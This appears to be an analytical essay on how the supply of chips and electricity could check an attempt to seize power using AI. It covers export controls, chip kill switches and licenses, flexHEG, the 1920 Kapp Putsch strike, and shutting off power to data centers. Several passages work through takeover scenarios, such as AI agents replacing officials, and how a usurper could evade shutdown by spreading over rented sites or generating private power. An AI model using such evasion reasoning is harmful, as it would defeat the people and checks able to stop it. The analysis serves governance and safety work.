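The American company Nvidia designs AI chips but does not manufacture them. Its designs provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a January summary of Epoch AI's research. Google's share may have grown since then. Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that they had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

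All three designers rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its factories, or *fabs*, print circuits onto silicon wafers one layer at a time. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet light can also make fairly advanced chips, but they need more steps and usually leave more of the chips defective.

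The processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough for the processor to run at full speed. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest. Another factory joins the processor and memory on a single base, a step called *advanced packaging*. Server makers then build these packages into racks for data centers.

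The shares below, except in the first row, come from closelooknet (2026), an unsigned analysis from February, and are best treated as rough estimates. For memory and packaging, it gives only the two largest companies' combined share, so the table shows the lowest concentration index consistent with that share.

| Step | Largest suppliers | Concentration index by company |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, more than 60% | At least 3,600 |
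| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC, 92% | About 8,500 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, 88% together | At least 3,870 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and ASE, 75% together | At least 2,800 |

Making EUV machines is the most concentrated step in the chip supply chain, but if ASML refused to sell more of them, the supply of chips would take a long time to fall. Fabs could keep using the machines they already have, as long as they got spare parts and repairs. A shortage of memory or packaging would hold up production much sooner, because every new AI chip needs both.

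Having more chip designers does little to spread control while they all use the same fabs. TSMC could refuse to make chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon all at once. Taiwan's government, an invading army or an American official threatening sanctions might be able to order it to do so. An interruption in Taiwan would also hurt China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

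### Who owns the chips already installed

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google holds the most, about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022 (Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*).

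If the other four companies had equal shares of 11.5 percent and all remaining owners were small, the concentration index would be

25² + 4 × 11.5² ≈ 1,150

which is equivalent to nearly nine equal-sized owners. The true figure is higher, because the shares are not equal, but ownership is still much less concentrated than any step of manufacturing.

AI compute is more concentrated by country than by owner. Since 2022, 72 percent of it has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. These two shares alone give a concentration index of nearly 5,300, equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized holders. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The five largest owners are all American, so one government could put pressure on all of them.

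AI developers often rent their chips from other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and that Anthropic rents mostly from Amazon and Google. A cloud company can close a customer's account within minutes, which makes it one of the few outsiders able to stop an AI developer that tries to seize power. Nobody outside Google can cut off Google's own AI laboratory in this way. Cloud companies may also lose some of their power over OpenAI and Anthropic, since both are reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

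### What a year without new chips would change

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024, as You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports. Suppose that the total installed compute doubles at the same rate and every fab stops for a year. Without the halt, the total would have grown by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5. The share of it that the halt removes is therefore

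1 − 2^(−12/9) ≈ 0.60

or 60 percent of what would have existed. It removes none of what exists today.

When sales have grown steadily for several years, the installed total grows at nearly the same rate. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would raise the loss to 62 percent. The growth rate may change. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence, though not statistically significant, of a further slowdown since 2024.

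A halt would severely set back anyone whose plan depends on having far more compute next year, such as a company that intends to automate its research and then build a robot army. It would not hinder a president who already commands enough data centers. Only the owners of those data centers, or someone who can cut off their electricity, could stop him.

Stopping production would also protect whoever is ahead by freezing everyone's position, though continued production doesn't necessarily help the others catch up. If the United States kept getting 78 percent of new compute for a year, and new chips made up 60 percent of the total by the end of that year, its share of the total would rise from 72 to about 76 percent. Recent production has made ownership more concentrated, both by country and among the five largest companies.

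### How well denial has worked against China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine there. China therefore has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, runs a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest for AI, yet it has only 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use. They then worked out which chips Huawei had probably installed, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about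 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, they equal about 690,000 H100s, roughly a third of the computing power in the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter later that year. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei can't meet demand even in China, and in September 2026 it shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. A third country under a chip embargo would therefore have one fewer seller to turn to.

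Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the amount at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips. A data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips do, and an H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. If that is roughly right, China has received more computing power from smuggled and diverted Nvidia chips than from all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March.

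China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz thinks chip smuggling could account for the difference (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

Chinese companies also had legal ways to get American compute. Until recently they could generally rent chips in other countries, as Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* notes, so a model developer in Beijing could use a data center in Malaysia without importing anything. In January 2026 the American government also began considering, case by case, sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about twelve times the computing power of Horinger.

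A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts the rentals. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, it also requires licenses for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, most of them in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign fabs. One reason to tighten access to fabs was that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had turned up in a Huawei processor. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024 after the discovery.

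The new rule is too recent to judge by its results. Rhodium Group has estimated, for two American policies, how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
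| Strictly enforces limits on rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

In these estimates, strict enforcement makes a large difference if China's own chip industry struggles and a much smaller one if it succeeds. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

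China trails America by much less in AI models than in compute. Its best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is only about three months behind American closed models. Chinese developers are also learning to do some of their work without Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Denying China chips seems to have limited how much AI it can run far more than how good its AI is, although its models might have fallen further behind without the leaks and rentals of chips.

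### Building the controls into the chip

Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, and the seller has little say over its use afterward. Several proposals would build some control into the chip itself.

The simplest is a *location check*. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, takes at least 38 milliseconds. A faster reply proves that the chip is closer. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software of this general kind, which customers could choose to install.

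Location checks could expose smuggling, unless the smuggler extracts the chip's secret key. They wouldn't reveal who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Beijing were renting it. They also wouldn't help against a ruler who misuses chips that are where they should be.

A chip with an *expiring license* works only while it has a valid digital permit, and it slows down or stops if nobody renews the permit. Suppose each license lasts 30 days and the renewal dates are evenly spread. If the issuer refused all renewals, half of the chips would stop within 15 days and the rest within 30. The issuer would therefore have control over existing chips, which a chip factory does not have.

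However, only chips made with the feature would need licenses. If every chip made from today had it and compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, licensed chips would provide 60 percent of the world's compute after one year and 84 percent after two. That supports Gomes's argument that governing new production is enough, at least for dangers several years away.

### FlexHEG and rules that rival countries set together

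The most ambitious proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, which Aarne and Petrie (2025) develop in *Part III* for ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which could let others verify claims about what the chip had done and would do. Countries could use flexHEGs to check one another's AI projects or to enforce rules they had agreed on.

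Rivals would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if they can't agree on one design, two blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the chip would lock unless the outputs matched. A backdoor hidden in one bloc's processor could not then approve anything alone. The duplication might raise the cost of the security from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. It would also give each bloc a veto, because a hidden flaw that made its processor give a different output would be enough to lock the other bloc's chips.

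A cheaper option is for each bloc to build the protective enclosure for the other's chips, since each has a motive to make the enclosure hard to open. Aarne and Petrie think this would not work for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could plant a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival.

Inspectors would also need to catch tampering at the factory. One suggestion is to take apart and test a random 1 in 1,000 devices. If an attacker has slipped in *n* compromised ones, the chance of catching at least one is

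1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63 percent for 1,000 devices but only 0.1 percent for one. Sampling is therefore a fairly good defense against somebody building a secret data center, which takes many chips. It is a very poor one against somebody who needs a single compromised device to copy a secret model out of the system. For a model that anyone can already download, there is nothing left to steal.

Aarne and Petrie list *balance of power guarantees* as a possible use of flexHEGs, and weigh them against guarantees of each country's sovereignty. One such guarantee might stop any country's chips from joining a training run above an agreed size, so that no country could suddenly pull ahead. The countries could require several approvers or a supermajority to consent to any change in the rules. Updates would expire after a limited time, and a baseline set of rules would serve as a fallback and a bill of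 rights.

The default when approvers disagree matters as much as who the approvers are. If chips stop working until there is a new agreement, any one approver can shut down everyone's data centers by withholding consent. If chips keep running under the old rules, an approver who benefits from those rules can keep them in place indefinitely. A fallback that permits ordinary work and forbids only the most dangerous uses would reduce both problems, though the approvers would have to agree on it in advance.

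The system would also depend on countries registering the AI chips that lack the device, and on intelligence agencies looking for hidden stockpiles. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered compute, and they think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. They consider this tolerable because the most dangerous models would need more hardware, but that argument gets weaker as free models improve.

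As with nuclear weapons, a balance between countries does little to protect people from their own government. If China, the United States and the European Union each hold a key, an American president who cancels an election still has the American key and an agreed share of the chips. Foreign governments could refuse to renew his licenses, if the rules let them, but that would be intervening in another country's politics, and they might do the same to a legitimate president. A treaty like the one in *AI 2040: Plan A* would have the same problem.

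### Who would hold the keys

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML could remotely disable the EUV chipmaking machines it had sold to TSMC if China invaded Taiwan, and that it had reassured Dutch officials of this. A remote shutdown would deny an invader the fabs' output, but it would also stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips. One company and whichever government could direct it would control that decision.

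A chip's maker is the obvious choice to hold the keys to a kill switch, since it writes the chip's built-in software. But in August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, its chief security officer wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to take this position, since a foreign buyer who thinks Washington can turn off its data center will look for another supplier, even a worse one.

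If a government agency held the keys, companies would lobby it. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the US Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that allegedly supplied American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's export-control bureau. The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, after the reports caused a scandal. An agency that answered to the president would also be unable to act as a check on presidential power.

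A country that wanted chip licenses to protect its own constitution would have to divide the keys among people the head of government can't dismiss, such as judges, legislators of different parties and perhaps the states. These people would need a way to refuse a license to a particular data center without shutting down hospitals and banks that run on the same kind of chip. None of the main chip proposals works this out in detail, because they mostly address foreign rivals, terrorists and AI systems out of human control.

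### One copy or a million

Someone who only wants to run a good AI model doesn't need many chips. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.5 terabytes when compressed, and one Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights takes 11 chips. Servers usually hold eight, so an operator would use two servers, with 16 chips in total, which leaves about 750 gigabytes for the model's working memory. At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, renting all 16 would cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month.

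Many companies, universities and criminal groups could afford that. A government trying to deny it to all of them would have to track every pair of servers in the world. Weaker models need even less, and some run on a single consumer graphics card.

Running many copies takes far more hardware. If a set of 16 H200 chips could run 100 AI agents at a time, replacing a million officials and office workers would take 160,000 chips. The actual number of agents per set depends on the model and the task. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so 160,000 of them would have twice the estimated capacity of Horinger. Very few organizations own that much compute, and the cooling equipment it needs is visible in satellite images.

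Chip controls would therefore hinder some routes to power much more than others. A small group looking for flaws in an army's robots might need a thousand AI agents, which 160 chips could run. Mass persuasion doesn't take many chips either. With the same number of agents per chip, 1,600 chips could complete in about ten days the 2.3 million hours of conversation needed to reach 10 million voters. Running a country without its civil servants, or automating a large company's research, takes far more chips, so the chips' suppliers and owners have a real chance to refuse.

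Any limit on compute would need frequent revision. Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips have better memory and faster links to one another. Each unit of raw compute could therefore run about 77 percent more agents than a year before. Under a cap that counted only operations per second, an owner could have replaced old chips with new ones and run that many more agents without exceeding the cap.

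## Electricity and the ability to shut data centers down

A power cut can stop installed chips, which an embargo on new chips would leave running. Cutting off electricity helped defeat a coup in March 1920, when German workers stopped Berlin's power, transport and offices. The men who had seized the city gave up within five days.

### The Kapp Putsch

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army after the First World War. Early in 1920 the defense minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the Freikorps, volunteer units made up mostly of former soldiers, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz rejected the order and sent one of the units, the 5,000-man Ehrhardt Brigade, to Berlin. *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider, 2021) recounts that Noske asked the commanders in the capital for protection that night, and they told him their soldiers would not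 fire on other soldiers. The government fled to Dresden and then to Stuttgart.

| Date in March 1920 | What the plotters did | What their opponents did |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 13 | Occupied the government district; Wolfgang Kapp, an East Prussian official, declared himself chancellor | Social Democratic leaders called a general strike, and the main unions joined |
| Sunday 14 | Held the ministries | Began the strike in Berlin; the Communists, who had first refused, now backed it |
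| Monday 15 | Still held the ministries | Spread the strike to the whole country |
| Tuesday 16 | Still held the ministries | The civil servants' federation joined the strike call |
| Wednesday 17 | Gave up | Kept striking, now for political reforms |
| Tuesday 23 | | Went back to work |

Twelve million people joined the strike. Trains, trams and buses stopped running, and nobody delivered mail, connected telephone calls or printed newspapers. By Monday, electricity, gas and water had failed in Berlin, according to *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch* from German History in Documents and Images. The central bank refused to pay the rebel soldiers. Kapp offered the unions seats in his government. When their leader, Carl Legien, refused, Kapp threatened to summarily execute strike leaders and pickets. Soldiers fired on strikers in several towns, but the strike continued.

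The blackout was partial and affected some districts more than others. In a diary entry from March 17, translated by German History in Documents and Images, the artist Käthe Kollwitz wrote that Berlin's western districts had electric light because students and schoolchildren were keeping it on. They were helping a volunteer corps that a former officer had founded less than six months earlier to run utilities during strikes. Kollwitz's own working-class district was completely dark. By March 22 the street pumps there were failing, and her husband, a doctor, despaired of what the food shortage would do to children.

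### How much the strike achieved

Historians disagree about whether the strikers or the officials deserve the credit. In a 1967 book, Johannes Erger mainly credited officials who refused or delayed Kapp's orders, and argued that the strike alone would have been too weak. This view dominated West German research for decades, according to *Die Einheit der Arbeiterbewegung rettete die junge Republik*, a literature review by Czitrich-Stahl and Holze in a Marxist journal. East German historians credited the Communist Party, but Czitrich-Stahl and Holze reject that explanation because the party was too small. Schneider, writing for a foundation close to the Social Democrats, says the unions saved democracy.

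On the first morning, Arnold Brecht, a senior official in the chancellery, left the building with its official stamps in his coat so that Kapp's decrees would lack them. In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966) gives equal weight to the shallowness of the plot, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most top civil servants. As an official himself, he had reason to think well of them. But in *Morgan Philips Price on Workers’ Councils and the Kapp Putsch*, Price, a British reporter with no such reason, also describes large parts of the middle and lower bureaucracy passively resisting.

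Brecht's equal division seems about right, partly because the two groups overlapped. Many officials were themselves on strike, and those who stayed at their desks could hardly have run a country without trains or telephones. One of the regional studies that Czitrich-Stahl and Holze review finds that the strike and the armed workers of the Ruhr also kept the general there, who sympathized with Kapp, from openly joining him. That fits Singh's theory that officers wait to see who will win.

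Nobody repeated the 1920 strike when Hitler took power in 1933. Schneider blames mass unemployment, a divided labor movement and resignation in the face of an opponent who seemed too strong. Brecht adds that officials who defied Kapp in 1920 were obeying the constitutional president, whereas in 1933 the president appointed Hitler chancellor. People seem much more willing to cut off a usurper than a leader who took office lawfully and then removed the checks on his power.

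### Coal miners and oil tankers

The Berlin strikers belonged to a generation of workers with unusual power over energy. *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell 2009) argues that this power came from coal. Most of the coal came from a few regions and moved along narrow routes, from the mine to the railway to the port or power station. Many people worked at the junctions on these routes, and a stoppage at one junction could shut down distant factories and cities. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries as a whole. Mitchell thinks that fear of such strikes helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept universal suffrage and the welfare state.

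Mitchell argues that oil weakened this power. Oil rises under its own pressure, so producing it takes fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace railway crews. Tankers can change destination at sea, so when workers in one country strike, buyers turn to another. Strikers could block the main route that coal travelled, but oil moved through a network with many ways around a blockage. Mitchell says American planners promoted oil in postwar Europe partly to weaken the coal miners.

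Mitchell's examples show that oil had weak points too. For two weeks in 1948, Iraqi workers shut down K3, a pumping station where a pipeline from Kirkuk divided. The company surrounded the station with machine guns and armored cars and cut off the strikers' food. Thirty years later, strikes by Iranian oil workers did a great deal to bring down the shah. Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, points out that Mitchell warns against treating forms of energy as the cause of forms of politics after he has argued at length in a way that seems to do just that.

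Opponents of an elected government can also interrupt the electricity supply. In May 1974, Protestant workers in Northern Ireland who opposed sharing power with Catholics cut the output of the region's power stations. The elected power-sharing government collapsed after two weeks.

### When machines run the plants

Even before AI, generating electricity required far fewer workers than coal mining once did, and a large gas-fired power station now needs only a few dozen. AI could replace many of them. Control-room staff would probably be replaced first because they work at screens, while the crews who repair lines and transformers would keep their jobs until robots could do the work. Volunteers could restore only part of Berlin's electricity in 1920, but they might have restored much more with an AI system telling each of them which valve to turn. This is one reason to take seriously Forethought's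 claim that AI workers could defeat strikes.

Kapp needed clerks, bankers, telephone operators and railway crews, and millions of them refused to work. But a ruler who replaces these people with AI depends instead on data centers, which must run without interruption and use a great deal of electricity. The high-voltage network is a grid in Mitchell's sense, since power can usually flow around a broken line. The last few kilometers to a data center are more like a coal railway, because all the power typically arrives through one or two substations. A handful of people can cut it there, but they are also much easier to guard, bribe or replace than the 12 million who went on strike against Kapp.

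### How much power data centers use

Data centers used 447 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use 565 in 2026, according to a forecast in IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026). That is an average of 51 gigawatts in 2025 and 64 in 2026. The 2025 figure is about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity and covers email, banking and video as well as AI. The United States uses a little under half of the total.

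The largest sites now draw about a gigawatt each, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Judging by the estimates for Horinger, SpaceX's Colossus 2 is equivalent to some 1.16 million H100 chips. An Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips equals about 180 H100s and draws around 132 kilowatts. If Colossus 2 uses mostly such racks, it has about 6,400 of them, and with a fifth more power for cooling and losses it needs

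6,400 × 132 kW × 1.2 ≈ 1.0 GW

Other American projects are similar in size or larger. According to plans their owners announced in 2025, the site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, would reach 1.2 gigawatts, and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, would reach about 2.2. Meta's site in Louisiana would eventually reach 5 gigawatts, nearly as much as New York City uses on average.

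### Who can cut the supply

| Who | What they can do | How quickly | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator, which balances supply and demand | Order utilities to cut customers off | Minutes | Needs a shortage or fault as grounds |
| Utility, which owns the local lines | Open the switches at the substation | Seconds | Contracts, regulators and courts |
| Regulator | Refuse a connection or withdraw a permit | Months to years | Appeals and political pressure |
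| Owner of the building, servers or generators | Switch off its own equipment | Minutes | Useless if the owner is the plotter |
| Government | Order any of the others to act, or send police | Hours to days | Courts, and whether people obey |
| Gas supplier, for a site with its own gas plant | Close the pipeline valve | Minutes to hours | Contracts, regulators and courts |

A data center on the public grid therefore depends on several organizations, each of which has nearly a veto over its operation. Suppose a usurper rents his data center, and the grid operator, the utility and the landlord each have a 30 percent chance of refusing to serve him. If they decide independently, the chance that his data center keeps running is 0.7³, or about 34 percent. If he owns the building and generates his own electricity from gas, he depends only on the gas supplier. If that supplier is also 30 percent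 likely to refuse, his chance rises to 70 percent.

None of the outside organizations can tell what the servers are doing. A utility's meter records only how much electricity a data center uses, so the utility's managers would have to learn about a seizure of power some other way and then be willing to break a contract. In the United States, the energy secretary can also issue emergency orders to power plants and grid operators, and used this authority in 2025 to keep coal plants open past their planned closing dates. A president who had canceled an election could try to use it to keep a data center supplied.

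Cutting off a very large customer also creates risks for everyone else. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, as their systems were designed to do. Demand fell by 1,500 megawatts within a couple of minutes, and operators had to reduce generation to keep the voltage from rising too far.

### The Texas law and other rules for emergencies

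In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas wells in Texas, and the grid operator, ERCOT, had to cut off power to millions of homes. More than 200 people died. Data centers have since requested grid connections for far more power than the state now uses, and in June 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6, partly to prevent data centers from running while homes lose power again.

The law covers users of 75 megawatts or more. If they connect after December 31, 2025, their utility must have the equipment and procedures to cut them off when ERCOT orders blackouts, unless they count as critical industry. Some people call this the law's "kill switch". Before a shortage requires blackouts, ERCOT can also tell large users with enough backup generation to either run it or reduce their demand. A separate voluntary program pays large users to cut back with at least a day's notice. A data center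 needs the state regulator's approval to take power directly from an existing power plant, and the regulator can approve this on the condition that the data center gives up the power in an emergency.

In January 2026 the board of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, backed a plan to cut power to new large users early in a shortage if they had not supplied their own generation. The same month, during a winter storm, the US energy secretary authorized ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to have data centers run their backup generators. Ireland, where data centers use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, decided in December 2025 that new ones must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match their full demand.

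These rules are weak political safeguards. They allow cuts when electricity is short, but ERCOT has no authority to disconnect a company because its chief executive is attempting a coup. The cuts they provide for also last only hours. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users accepted cuts for 0.25 percent of the time, or about 22 hours a year. But the Texas law puts working switches and practiced procedures in place, so in a constitutional crisis people would need to settle only who could lawfully order a shutdown.

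The Irish and PJM rules protect other customers by encouraging data centers to generate their own power. This works against a political safeguard, because a data center that generates its own power no longer depends on the grid.

### Power plants on the data center's own land

Nearly every data center can run without the grid for a while. Batteries take over at once and supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The generators usually have enough fuel for one or two days, and can run longer if trucks can deliver more. Larger battery installations can supply a site for several hours.

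Developers now also build permanent power plants, mostly because the grid can't connect their data centers soon enough. When Musk's company xAI opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024, it brought in gas turbines on trailers. Aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35 of them, which local environmental groups said were operating without permits. The county health department approved 15 in July. The department had the legal power to stop the turbines, but took about a year to decide, and the data center ran throughout.

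Regulators have been firmer about existing power plants. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected an agreement that would have let Amazon take more electricity directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Amazon and the plant's owner rewrote their deal in 2025 so that the power would travel over the public grid, where the utility can cut it off.

A data center with a private gas plant still depends on a pipeline company, which could refuse to supply it. One gigawatt of efficient gas-fired generation burns around 160 million cubic feet of gas a day, too much to store on site for long. Solar panels and batteries would remove that dependence. A one-gigawatt site would need at least 4 gigawatts of panels, covering some 80 square kilometers, so nobody could build it in secret. Once it was running, though, outsiders could turn it off only by force.

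### Waiting years for turbines and transformers

Since a private plant frees a data center from the grid, the companies that make turbines might seem to have a veto over who gets free of it. Three of them dominate: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. By 2025 they were supplying roughly two-thirds of the turbine capacity for gas plants under construction around the world. If they divided that equally, they would have 22.2 percent each, and the concentration index would be at least

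3 × 22.2² ≈ 1,480

which is equivalent to fewer than seven equal-sized suppliers. Unequal shares would raise it, as would any large company among the rest. The three have a much larger share of the biggest and most efficient turbines. If they had that whole market in equal parts, the index would be 3,333.

Buyers of turbines and large transformers wait years for delivery. GE Vernova ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of turbines and planned to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year in 2026. At that rate, a customer at the back of the line would wait about four years. Large transformers raise or lower the voltage between power plants, the grid and big users. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait for them at 128 weeks in mid-2025, or about two and a half years, and at 144 weeks for the type that power plants use. IEA's *Data centre electricity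 use surged in 2025* describes a rush to find solutions as such bottlenecks worsen.

Some data-center developers have avoided relying on the three large makers by buying fuel cells, banks of piston engines like those in ships, and small turbines derived from jet engines. In December 2025, the developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts from Boom Supersonic, a startup that had set out to build an airliner. These alternatives often cost more to run, but the added expense would probably not deter someone trying to seize power.

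Even a willing manufacturer can lose control of where its turbines go. Siemens sold four to a Russian company for a power station on the Russian mainland, and in 2017 they turned up in Crimea, where European sanctions forbade their use. Siemens sued in Russian courts to get them back and lost. The waiting lists slow anyone who orders turbines now, including a government's rivals, but as with chips, they don't affect equipment already installed. A company that ordered its turbines in 2024 for ordinary commercial reasons will have its own power supply, however it later decides to use it.

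### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

During the 2026 war with Iran, drones hit Amazon's cloud data centers as Iran retaliated against American and Israeli attacks. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another had damaged one in Bahrain by hitting close to it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting did further damage. Banks, payment firms and a delivery app in the Emirates lost service.

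Amazon divides its cloud region in the Emirates into three groups of data centers so that customers can keep operating if one group fails, but the attack impaired two. At one site, the fire department had the final say over the electricity while it fought the fire, and it shut off both the grid supply and the backup generators.

Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world, and those who had prepared could do so within hours. An enemy who wanted to stop a particular AI system would have to hit every site that could run it, and some might be in neutral countries. Each data center is still an easy target, even for cheap drones, because it is large, fixed and visible from space. A government that expects such attacks has a reason to spread its computing over many smaller sites with their own power, which would also be harder for its own citizens to shut down. Under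 the treaty in *AI 2040: Plan A*, by contrast, governments agree in advance on how to destroy data centers.

### What a power cut would stop

Nvidia lists a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts for its server with eight H200 chips. With a fifth more for cooling and losses, each server needs about 12.2 kilowatts. One gigawatt therefore feeds

1,000,000 ÷ 12.24 ≈ 82,000 servers

with about 650,000 chips. A 2-megawatt diesel generator, a common size for data-center backup, feeds about 160 servers. Two servers are enough for one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and they need about as much power as a large house's standby generator can produce.

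The table applies these figures to the chip counts worked out earlier, which assumed that 16 chips could run 100 AI agents.

| Use | Chips | Power | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 | 24 kW | A generator on a small trailer |
| 1,000 agents looking for flaws in an army's robots | 160 | 245 kW | One truck-mounted generator |
| Conversations with 10 million voters in ten days | 1,600 | 2.4 MW | Two large diesel generators |
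| A million AI officials | 160,000 | 245 MW | A power station |

A power cut is almost useless against the first three. A group of hackers drawing 245 kilowatts from a truck-mounted generator would burn about 1,600 liters of diesel a day, at 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, and one tanker truck could supply that for more than two weeks. They would also be hard to find, since a supermarket might use as much power.

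Running the million AI officials would take a thousand times as much fuel, about 1.6 million liters a day. Delivering it would take 53 tanker trucks a day, each carrying 30,000 liters, on roads that strikers or soldiers could block. Without a private gas plant, the ruler's administration would run on stored fuel for a day or two and then begin to fail, somewhat faster than Kapp's did. Training a new leading model or automating a large company's research takes even more power, so a power cut would stop those too.

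The ruler's best defense is to move his AI officials to many ordinary data centers. A million of them would need only about 0.4 percent of the power that the world's data centers use on average, so he could rent space at dozens of sites, in several countries if foreign owners would let him. His opponents would then have to cut off all of these sites or persuade their owners to close his accounts. Closing his accounts would do less harm to everyone else.

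Cutting the power is also too slow to be a good way to stop a coup on the night it happens. Ghana's government fell in 1981 within hours of the first shots, and a data center's backup fuel lasts longer than that. Power cuts can still help people resist a regime in its first weeks, as in 1920.

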